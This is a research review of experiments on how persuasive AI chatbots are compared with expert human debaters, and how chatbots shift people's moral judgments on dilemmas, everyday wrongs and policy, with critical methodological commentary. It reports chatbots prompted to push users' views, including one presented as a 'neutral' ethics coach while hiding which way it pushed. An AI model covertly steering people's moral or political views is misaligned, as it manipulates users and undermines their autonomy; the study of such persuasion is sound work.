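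Together, differences in the model, the subject and whether people could reply accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. But none of these differences was significant on its own, and twelve results are too few to support several explanations at once. The search for studies also ended in May 2025, before the studies of newer models and more demanding human opponents. The average therefore does not contradict later evidence that a particular kind of AI, used in a particular way, persuades better than people do.

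### The contest with experts

The argument that persuasive AI will shift power depends on AI being more persuasive than the people a campaign might hire. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited such people and gave them time to prepare. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran three studies of attitudes and a fourth on charitable donations, which a later section covers.

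As in the 707-issue experiments, participants came from Prolific, received about £12 an hour and rated their attitudes before and after the conversation, but the study covered only ten positions on British policy. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as an active control, an AI that discussed a non-political subject. The text conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

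The models were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, from GPT-4o to newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All were instructed to provide plenty of information, the instruction that had worked best in the 707-issue experiments. The table lists the groups of human opponents and how much more AI changed attitudes than each group did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection | AI's lead (pp) |
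|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruited through Prolific | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Successful competitors in international debating | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Elite debaters given a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Staff of a British fundraising firm | 5.9 |

The elite debaters included four world champions and eleven continental champions. They chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. Each also held about five practice conversations with real participants, lasting about an hour and a half in total. The debaters got to know the website this way but received no feedback on how persuasive they had been. The selected laypeople had practiced in the tournament, where they learned only whether they had reached the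 next round.

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received £140 an hour, saw the issues a week in advance and could win the same prizes as the selected laypeople. Even so, they moved attitudes by only 6.9 percentage points relative to the control group. Their fundraising experience apparently gave them little advantage in typed arguments about policy.

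AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points in the first two studies. Subtracting its lead over each human group implies that random laypeople moved them by roughly 6 points and elite debaters by roughly 9. Skill therefore seems to have mattered, but AI moved attitudes about 50% more than the elite debaters, the best-performing group of uncoached humans.

AI also converted 48% of the people who had initially opposed the position, while the human groups converted between 24% and 34%. As in the election experiments, these percentages depend on how far people move and how many start near the dividing line.

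A few people could still be far more persuasive than the average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much individual human persuaders differed from one another and found none who exceeded AI. Their estimate is less certain for the debaters, who averaged only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure one person's ability well. The statistical model initially put the variation among debaters at zero, which is implausible, so the researchers replaced it with an estimate of 0.7pp based on all the groups. If that is about right, a debater who matched AI would be extraordinarily rare, but the study could have missed an exceptional persuader with so few conversations per debater.

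### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second study, the researchers tried to close the gap by giving elite debaters a tool for practicing against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could also review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points.

It is unclear how much the coaching helped. AI's estimated lead over uncoached debaters is 4.6pp overall, but 6.0pp when they are compared only with the AI in their own study, so coaching might have reduced the gap by anything from half a point to two points. The researchers also did not randomly assign debaters to coaching. The coached and uncoached debaters took part in different studies, and the two groups differed somewhat. Coached debaters wrote slightly longer messages, averaging 59 words instead of 54, and took 110 seconds between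 messages instead of 95, though the tool may have improved what they wrote.

The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words per message and answered in less than a second. To see how much this mattered, the researchers created a version with roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Adding a delay was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day to bring the overall average toward the debaters' 51 words:

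next target = (51 − share collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Suppose the researchers have collected 40% of the conversations and the AI's messages have averaged 60 words. To bring the overall average to 51, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words for the remaining 60%. In practice, the restricted AI averaged 55 words and waited 92 seconds.

With these restrictions, AI was 4.2pp less persuasive, which put it level with the coached debaters. This is the best evidence that AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time available. However, the experiment restricted length and speed together, so it does not show which mattered more.

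### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text helped because it contained more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. The restrictions also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell less, by between 6 and 7 points.

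The researchers then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship was equally strong among the human groups alone, so it does not simply reflect the difference between people and machines. Like the 44% in the 707-issue experiments, the 89% describes differences between groups, not between individual participants.

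The comparison used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 claims to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The restricted AI's results are consistent with additional claims having less and less effect. If every claim had added the 0.30pp estimated in the 707-issue experiments, 25 more claims would have added 7.5pp, but the actual difference was 4.2pp.

When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and unrestricted AI was 0.9 percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance. The uncertainty still allows for an AI advantage of about 3 points, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference. As in the 707-issue experiments, the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so better preparation or clearer thinking could explain part of the relationship between the number of claims and persuasion.

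Writing style is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally", than human persuaders, and that these words were associated with greater compliance. In the expert contest, AI used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Confident wording may help in a trivia quiz, where people have little else to judge by, but it does not seem to explain success in a longer argument about policy.

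It is also possible that the humans were using methods that do not rely on facts. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on information. AI was 6.0 percentage points more persuasive than humans were in these conversations, which were no more persuasive than those in which humans relied on information.

The debates with GPT-4, which come from separate research, partly test the explanation based on quantity. GPT-4 had to write very short messages, and without personal information it was not clearly more persuasive than ordinary people, which fits that explanation. With personal information it was more persuasive than they were, even though it still wrote less. This suggests that AI can also gain an advantage in other ways.

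### How well the result holds up

Participants were not told whether they were talking with a person, but many could probably guess, because no person can write 294 words in under a second. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, participants correctly identified GPT-4 in about three out of four debates, even though its messages were short.

Slowing the restricted AI down also made it seem more human, and participants rated it 7.5 points higher for human-likeness. If people defer to machines on matters of fact, the restricted AI may have lost some persuasiveness because it seemed less like a machine. Salvi and colleagues found that people who thought they had debated an AI moved further toward their opponent's position, but they may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because the arguments were so good. Seeming more human could explain part of the difference in persuasiveness, but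 the relationship between claims and persuasion among the human groups makes it unlikely to explain all of it.

Telling participants about the AI could change the result in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But in an experiment described earlier, disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. A campaign that had to disclose both its use of AI and its purpose might therefore lose some of the measured advantage.

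Unequal dropout is a less serious problem. In the first two studies, participants talking with humans were more likely to leave before giving a final answer than those talking with AI. To check whether this explained AI's lead, the researchers recalculated it under unfavorable assumptions about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive. AI also had an advantage in participants' first conversations, before they could get used to the task, and in 45 of 49 subgroups.

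The choice of participants and issues limits the result more. The participants had all volunteered for paid conversations, and the ten issues all concerned British policy. AI's lead over a good human might be smaller on a question such as whom to vote for, where more facts may not help much. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and someone deciding whether to vaccinate a child may give more weight to two sentences from a doctor she has known for years than to 37 claims from an unknown source.

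The website also prevented human persuaders from using some of their usual methods. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from submitting AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A debater who had researched an issue for hours therefore had to retype any evidence she wanted to use. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans, whereas real text campaigners could paste prepared answers. The debaters trailed the AI by 4.6pp under these restrictions, and a campaign with a good library of prepared replies might narrow that gap considerably.

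### What a speed limit changes

Whether it is fair to slow the AI depends on what one wants to find out. A campaign choosing between a chatbot and a team of canvassers has no reason to make the chatbot wait 92 seconds or limit it to 55 words, because its writing speed is part of what the campaign would be paying for. The unrestricted comparison is therefore the relevant one for the argument about power, and in that comparison AI was more persuasive than every group of people.

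Limiting the AI's speed gives a more useful test of whether it argues better than people do. When both had similar time and space to make their case, AI and coached debaters were equally persuasive. This gives little support to the idea that AI has discovered arguments or psychological techniques unknown to human experts. It does show that a language model can match some of the world's best debaters without its speed advantage or hours of practice for the task.

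The limit also matters for judging whether participants formed considered views. A person who receives a 294-word reply almost immediately has more to consider, but may have less chance to question it before more arrives. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility. They expected that hurried persuasion might fade sooner, but in a follow-up months later, AI's effect had not faded faster than the humans' (see the section on duration).

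If AI's lead comes mainly from writing faster, it should shrink in a spoken debate, because both sides would be limited by how fast people can listen, as they were when Natarajan debated IBM's machine. A human debater who sends 54 words every 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, including the time spent reading and thinking, while people commonly speak at around 150. A talking AI could not deliver 294 words in a second and still be understood.

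Human charm may add less to spoken persuasion than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which careful, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Comparing people with modern models in spoken conversation would separate the AI's advantage in writing speed from any advantage in choosing what to say. A simpler way to test whether speed explains the AI's advantage would be to let people paste prepared evidence into text conversations.

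## Whether moral judgments move as well

The persuaders who supplied more facts changed more minds about British policy, but facts settle fewer moral disputes than policy disputes. Two people can agree on all the consequences of a doctor breaking a promise to a patient and still disagree about whether it would be wrong.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out psychologists' reasons for expecting moral views to resist persuasion. People see their moral principles as part of who they are, so they may take an argument against a principle as an attack and suspect the speaker of a hidden motive. Many moral judgments also rest on feelings that an argument may not change. And most people think machines can't feel, so a chatbot seems an odd source of advice about cruelty or loyalty.

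Lyu and colleagues also give reasons to expect the opposite. A chatbot seems to have no interests of its own, so people may be less defensive with it. It can also patiently apply a principle to one hypothetical case after another.

Religion is a useful test of the idea that identity protects people from being persuaded by AI. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies and found that more religious people were more open to asking AI for moral advice. This seemed to be mainly because they look for moral guidance from many sources. A strong moral identity evidently doesn't keep people away from chatbots, though those who ask for advice may not be willing to change their views.

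### ChatGPT and the stranger on the bridge

The first experiments used a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge dilemma, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call these sacrificial dilemmas. Most people approve of throwing the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

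For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. A week later, they showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged one of two such dilemmas. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

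In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeated the bridge dilemma with 1,269 people in May 2023, but removed the argument from half of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
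|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT | 63 | 25 |
| 2022 | Moral advisor | 72 | 17 |
| 2023, with an argument | ChatGPT | 70 | 27 |
| 2023, with an argument | Moral advisor | 75 | 18 |
| 2023, recommendation only | ChatGPT | 77 | 23 |
| 2023, recommendation only | Moral advisor | 78 | 19 |

These gaps are far larger than any in the political experiments, but the two are not directly comparable. Neither moral experiment included a group that received no advice, so each gap combines the effect of advice in one direction with the effect of advice in the other. If 44% of people would have approved of pushing without advice, ChatGPT's answers in 2022 moved about 19 people in 100 each way.

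The 2022 figures also exclude most participants. Krügel and colleagues kept only the 767 people who could afterwards identify both the advice and its source, as they had preregistered. People who followed the advice may have remembered it better than people who ignored it, which would make the figures overstate the advice's influence.

Eighty percent of these participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice. Krügel and colleagues checked this by comparing the judgments that the two advice groups thought they would have made on their own. Because the advice was randomly assigned, those imagined judgments should have been about the same in both groups, but they differed almost as much as the real ones did. People apparently mistook a position they had just read for their own, although some may have wanted to look independent.

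The recommendation worked as well without an argument as with one. This looks like deference, although the participants who followed ChatGPT did not consider it much of an authority. They rated its moral authority lower than followers of the moral advisor rated his, but found its advice more plausible, even though the wording was the same. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people justified their choice afterwards. They think a dilemma is unpleasant and any advice offers an easy way to escape it. The next section covers the work of Landes and colleagues, who studied the role of reasons more closely.

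Emotions may limit ChatGPT's influence on moral decisions. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected moral decisions about as much as an expert's did, except for some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed advice from either source more readily, while trust in AI made no difference.

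In the trolley experiments, people read the advice before answering. In a dissertation, Wolff had participants decide first, then gave them advice from an AI or a person and let them decide again. Participants were much less likely to stick to their first decision when the advice opposed it, and AI and human advice had comparable effects. But they had made that decision only a few minutes earlier, so it was not yet a conviction.

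### Measuring two moral inclinations

A changed verdict on the bridge dilemma is hard to interpret, because someone who now approves of pushing the stranger may care more about saving five lives or object less to killing one person. Conway and Gawronski (2013) developed a process dissociation method for moral dilemmas that estimates these two inclinations separately. Lyu and colleagues used it with 20 dilemmas.

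In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, as when pushing a stranger saves five people. Moral rules against harming people and concern for the outcome then point in different directions. In the other ten, a similar act brings no net benefit, as it would if pushing the stranger only saved a parked car from damage. There, both rules and outcomes condemn it. The method needs two numbers for each person:

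- A is the share of no-benefit dilemmas in which the person calls the act wrong.
- B is the share of beneficial dilemmas in which the person calls the act wrong.

The outcome-based inclination, U (for utilitarian), and the rule-based inclination, D (for deontological), are then:

U = A − B

D = B ÷ (1 − U)

The formulas are based on the assumption that a person judges by outcomes in a share U of cases. In the rest, the person follows a rule against harm with probability D and otherwise accepts the act. A person judging by outcomes never calls a beneficial act wrong, so the share of beneficial acts called wrong is B = (1 − U) × D. When there is no benefit, a person judging by outcomes also calls the act wrong, so the share called wrong is A = U + (1 − U) × D. Subtracting B from A gives U.

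Suppose one person calls the act wrong in 90% of the no-benefit dilemmas and 50% of the beneficial ones. Then U = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and D = 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83. A second person calls it wrong in 60% of the no-benefit dilemmas and 50% of the beneficial ones, so her U = 0.10 and D = 0.50 ÷ 0.90 = 0.56. A questionnaire with only trolley-style dilemmas would give both people the same score. Process dissociation shows that the second person pays less attention to benefits (lower U) and is less averse to harm (lower D).

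The formula for D divides by zero when U is 1. Lyu and colleagues therefore excluded one person from their first study and four from their second, all of whom had judged every dilemma purely by outcomes.

### Twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that takes sides

Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from what would produce the greatest overall well-being. Of the 160 people who joined the first study, 124 completed it and stayed in the analysis. They first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with the chatbot they had been randomly assigned and gave a verdict after each discussion. The discussions were short, about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again.

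The table gives the average inclinations. The scores appear to be standardized, with zero as the overall average and one as roughly the typical spread between people.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | During | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcome-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Rule-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
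| Outcome-based | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and did not significantly change the other. The rule-based chatbot raised the rule-based inclination by 0.83, of which 0.60 (72%) remained two weeks later. The outcome-based chatbot raised the outcome-based inclination by 0.84, of which 0.68 (81%) remained.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that rule-based changes fade a little while the other kind is stable, because only the rule-based decline was statistically significant. But the two declines were nearly the same, at 0.23 and 0.16. To show that rule-based changes fade faster, they would have had to compare the two declines directly.

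The study had no neutral chatbot, so it could not measure how far people's judgments would have shifted just from discussing the dilemmas with a chatbot. This makes the effect of each chatbot on its own less certain than the difference between the two groups, which is the study's most reliable result. One group moved toward rules and the other toward outcomes, which neither repetition nor the novelty of a chatbot could easily explain. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by 0.52 on the rule-based inclination and 0.77 on the outcome-based one.

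Lyu and colleagues' claim that participants had internalized the arguments is harder to accept, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who had agreed with a chatbot that an act was wrong could remember that verdict two weeks later without having adopted any principle. The researchers chose the two-week gap partly to limit the effect of memory, but a dilemma about killing someone is fairly easy to remember. Using 20 new dilemmas at the final session would have been a much better test of whether participants had internalized the arguments.

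The fact that each chatbot moved only one inclination does little to rule out copying either, because copying verdicts can produce the same pattern. Suppose the first person in the earlier example adopts the outcome-based chatbot's verdict on a quarter of the dilemmas, picked at random, and answers the rest as before. The chatbot condemns every useless harm and accepts every beneficial one, so his A rises from 0.90 to 0.925 and his B falls from 0.50 to 0.375. U therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.55, while D stays at 0.83 (0.375 ÷ 0.45).

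He would appear to care more about outcomes and as much as before about rules, although he had only repeated what he was told. If he copied the rule-based chatbot instead, D would rise and U would fall. The outcome-based inclination (U) did fall in the group that talked with the rule-based chatbot, though not significantly in this study. The scores could therefore reflect either a new moral outlook or a few copied answers.

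### From dilemmas to abortion and gun control

In their second study, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the change carried over to subjects the chatbots had not discussed. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a control group that judged the dilemmas without a conversation. The shifts were again large. The rule-based chatbot raised the rule-based inclination by 0.63 compared with the control group, and this time it lowered the outcome-based one by 0.60. The outcome-based chatbot raised the outcome-based inclination by 0.61.

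Participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. People with a stronger rule-based inclination were less favorable to the policies. From this, the researchers estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening that inclination, had lowered agreement with ten of the policies and voting intentions for all 11. The estimated drops in agreement ranged from 0.22 points for several policies to 0.52 points for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion. The researchers found no such effect for the outcome-based chatbot.

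The policies included abortion rights, the death penalty, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists, and few people would oppose all of these on principle. Lyu and colleagues predicted the result from omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Because every policy was new, voting for it meant doing something that might be wrong, while rejecting it left things as they were. If this explanation is correct, the chatbot made people more cautious rather than giving them a position on guns or abortion. The researchers could test this by describing some of the policies as existing laws that the government wants to repeal.

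These figures are less certain than a direct comparison would be. They come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on the inclination by the relationship between the inclination and the policy ratings. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but their inclinations were not randomly assigned. Someone wary of new things might reject both harmful acts and new policies, and the analysis would count this as an effect of moral outlook. A difference between the average policy ratings of the chatbot and control groups would be better evidence that policy opinions had changed. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so the study does not show whether their caution lasted beyond it.

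Ordinary chatbots can lean toward a moral theory even without instructions to defend one. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and found a stronger omission bias in the models. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two classic dilemmas put more weight on outcomes from one version to the next. These leanings vary with the question and the version. If moral advice works as these experiments suggest, a routine update could change which way chatbots slightly push millions of people.

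### Everyday wrongs in Hong Kong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Unlike trolley problems, the scenarios described familiar misconduct, such as a manager promoting his incompetent relative or a father insisting that his son become a pilot like him.

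After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud in Chinese and reading its replies on a screen. The conversation was about the scenario in four cases and about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, in the other four. Then they rated the scenario again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight scenarios again.

The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. The prompt described the chatbot as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" but instructed it never to reveal which way it was pushing. It could encourage leniency by bringing up the pressure the wrongdoer was under, or strictness by bringing up the people he might have harmed. These considerations are relevant, but hiding the purpose behind a show of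 neutrality brings the method close to manipulation.

| Condition | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed toward strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed toward leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Immediately after the chat, the push toward strictness had moved ratings by 1.25 points and the push toward leniency by half a point. The scale is eight points long, so these shifts are about 16% and 6% of its length, roughly the range found in the political experiments.

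The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, but regression to the mean would also move them in those directions. The neutral conversations in the table do not rule out this explanation, because their average includes both low and high first ratings, so the upward and downward drifts cancel out.

Teng and colleagues answer the objection by splitting the neutral scenarios into those participants first rated above 5 and those they rated below 5. Ratings in neither group changed significantly over the five-minute chat, whereas the ratings the chatbot tried to change did. This is a good reply for the immediate effect, although for leniency the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.045). Little regression is to be expected over five minutes, because people can easily remember the number they chose.

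Neutral scenarios with high first ratings were rated significantly lower at the third rating, two weeks later, than at the second. The researchers attribute this to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed where they were, and Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But if unpersuaded ratings fall while persuaded ones stay level, the gap between them is closing, and some of the drop that remained at two weeks would have happened without the chatbot. A fair test would compare each scenario's change from first rating to last with the change in neutral scenarios that started equally high or low.

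The paper also claims that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. Ratings moved slightly further in the direction of the push, by 0.23 points when it was toward strictness and 0.17 when it was toward leniency. Neither change was close to statistically significant, and regression to the mean would have added to both.

Some of the reported effect sizes are unreliable too. The largest is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the main text. Both are values of Cohen's d, which divides a change by the typical spread between people, but the averages and spreads printed next to the figure imply a d of about 0.95. The paper also reports a d of 0.181 beside a test result that, with 51 people, corresponds to about 0.5. The raw averages still show the immediate shift, and they are a more reliable guide to it than the effect sizes.

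Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. We would expect someone who has really come to see an act as worse to want it punished more. Overall, the chatbot changed these ratings modestly just after the chat, but the effect was gone at the two-week follow-up. When the chatbot argued for strictness, punishment ratings were significantly higher only at the follow-up, and when it argued for leniency, they never changed significantly.

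Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to focus on immorality, and that psychologists regard punishment as a separate judgment. A person can come to think nepotism is worse without wanting harsher penalties for it. But the result also fits a shallower change, in which participants revised the one rating they had been discussing and little else.

In the study, answers to a question about a drunk woman on a bus shifted by half a point. That is much less than was claimed in the headline of an interview with the study's senior author, Benjamin Becker, in Ming Pao's *AI Era*, which said that five minutes could alter people's moral guidelines.

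### Distrusting the adviser and following the advice

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries that compared human moral advisors with artificial ones, meaning AI systems designed to give ethical recommendations. Participants generally trusted the humans more, especially when the advice was to judge by outcomes, but they still moved their own judgments toward the AI's advice. They moved further when that advice appealed to moral rules.

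The published summary gives no effect sizes, so the movement may have been small. The study is broader than the other experiments here, which each took place in one country or recruited from a single website. Its result also agrees with the trolley experiments, in which people followed ChatGPT about as often as they followed a moral advisor while granting it less authority, so saying they distrust AI apparently does little to stop people from following its advice.

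The distrust may also weaken once people read the advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with the columnist's on real dilemmas from readers of The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The 187 judges, who included business students, scholars and clergy, found both about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. People who judge advice by how useful it seems are not deferring blindly. But the judges were rating advice about somebody else's problem, so the result does not show that they would give up a view of their own.

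### Dilemmas and the convictions people live by

Teng and colleagues chose their eight scenarios from a larger set because people had rated them as moderately immoral, which left room for the ratings to move either way. People in the pilot study were not very sure of these ratings, and their average confidence ranged from 3.6 to 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. Choosing such scenarios is sensible for an experiment, but it means the chatbot was working on opinions that people held loosely. Rawls's standard requires certainty, so most of these opinions would not have counted as considered judgments.

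Sacrificial dilemmas are also far from the ordinary cases Rawls preferred. Participants are asked to accept that harming one person will certainly save the others and that there is no alternative, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Someone may refuse to push a stranger in front of a trolley because he doubts that a body would stop it. If a chatbot then persuades him that it would, he changes his verdict without changing his moral views.

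Lyu and colleagues do, however, cite research in which answers to dilemmas helped predict antisocial choices with real money at stake. In their own second study, the shift may also have reached subjects such as abortion, on which many Americans have firm opinions. If a direct comparison of the groups confirmed this, it would be better evidence of a change in people's moral outlook than their answers to trolley problems.

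People who live by a moral conviction have tested it far more than a questionnaire does. A vegetarian, for example, has applied her principle at hundreds of meals, explained it to relatives and given things up for it. She has probably heard most of the objections, and changing her mind would mean changing her habits too. Lemoine lost his freedom over his objection to the Iraq war, but he had given up nothing for his opinion of Asimov's third law. None of the experiments described here specifically recruited people who already acted on a moral principle and then had a chatbot argue against that principle.

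## Whether people follow the better reasons

If reasons change people's minds, worse reasons should change them less. Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, a standard moral dilemma, worked as well without an argument as with one, which is a reason to doubt that moral persuasion works this way. Almost nobody faces that choice, so Landes and colleagues tested advice on dilemmas from ordinary life.

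### The laptop and the uncle

In one of these dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. In another, someone must choose between a birthday party they promised to attend and a concert by their favorite band. Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for each option. In the laptop dilemma, the selfish advice was about what the extra $100 could pay for and included a prediction that the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice was about trust and keeping one's word.

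In the first experiment, 189 people in the United Kingdom read advice on six dilemmas. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, others that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then answered each dilemma on a 100-point slider between two options. People who read selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice. Participants considered Shields more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), but they followed both about equally. The experiment was too small to settle whether they followed one more than the other, because the margin of error on that difference was about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice.

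The second experiment is stronger evidence that the adviser's reputation matters little. The 490 participants first judged one dilemma, then tried "AdviceAI", supposedly an experimental system but actually GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to give either useful advice or advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version 71 points lower than the useful one on a 100-point scale.

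AdviceAI then appeared to comment on the original dilemma, using the text from the first experiment, and participants judged the dilemma again. The useless version's very poor record did not make its advice less persuasive. The published estimates imply that the selfish advice moved people by 17.6 points after either version, while the altruistic advice moved them by about 6 points after the useful version and 11 after the useless one.

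One explanation is that participants were judging the reasons for themselves, since a good argument is still good when it comes from an unreliable source. To test this, Landes and colleagues gave 663 new participants selfish advice and varied the justification. One group read the original text. Another read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, to keep the length similar. A third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

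The bare recommendation moved people 7 points toward the selfish option, and the original reasons were not significantly more persuasive. The absurd reasons moved people 7 points in the opposite direction, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution. They conclude that people defer to advice as long as it "seems good enough" and stop when something in it is obviously wrong.

### How bad the news is for good reasons

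The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the reasons added nothing. The published averages imply that the original reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation did. That gap could be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with a gap of about 7 points, which would mean that the reasons roughly doubled the effect.

The selfish reasons were also not very good. Anyone who had read the dilemma already knew that the online buyer would pay $100 more. In the first experiment, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. Someone who weighed the selfish reasons carefully could therefore have found that they added little to the recommendation. Landes and colleagues chose selfish advice for this experiment because it had been more persuasive in the previous one, but a strong argument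 that participants had not thought of would have been a better test.

Still, the bare recommendation came from a chatbot and contained no argument. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the change in people's answers may have come from thinking about the dilemma a second time. But together with the trolley results, this result suggests that people often follow a moral verdict without needing a reason for it.

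Participants' reports of what influenced them did not match how their answers changed, so asking people whether an argument convinced them is evidently a poor way to find out. Most said the chatbot had not affected their answer, and they tended to deny that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change their minds. Those who had read the original reasons also reported more rethinking than those who had read only the recommendation, although their answers had not moved significantly further.

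### What a person loses by taking a moral view on trust

Most people who believe there are more than four states of matter believe it because a physicist told them, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. Philosophers call this moral deference, and they disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it.

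The philosopher Sarah McGrath focuses on pure moral deference, in which a person already knows the relevant facts and asks only for the moral verdict. An example is someone who knows everything an expert knows about fish and asks the expert whether it is wrong to eat them. Asking whether fish feel pain would instead be deferring about biology. If there are moral truths, and some people know them better than others, pure moral deference should be as sensible as asking a physicist about matter. Yet it seems odd, which McGrath sees as a puzzle for moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them.

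Alison Hills offers an explanation that is compatible with moral truth. In her view, a person who defers may gain a true belief but lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to keep her promise to her uncle, and she does so without knowing why the promise matters. When a neighbor later offers to buy her bicycle and a stranger offers more, she has to ask again. If she had understood the chatbot's first answer, she could have worked out what to do about the bicycle, explained it to the stranger, and noticed if the neighbor's case was different.

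Landes and colleagues list other complaints about deference from the philosophical literature. A person who defers may be acting out of character, failing to develop virtues, or contributing nothing of her own to her community's moral discussions. They consider deference to a language model especially inappropriate, because the model produces likely sequences of words without commitment to their truth. That objection doesn't apply to considering the model's reasons, which a reader can judge for herself.

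Supporters of artificial moral advisors care more about whether people make the right decision. People are biased and often confused, and someone who follows a better judge may wrong fewer people. The uncle gets his laptop whether or not his niece understands why. This argument is serious, and it is strongest when a decision is urgent or the person's own judgment is poor.

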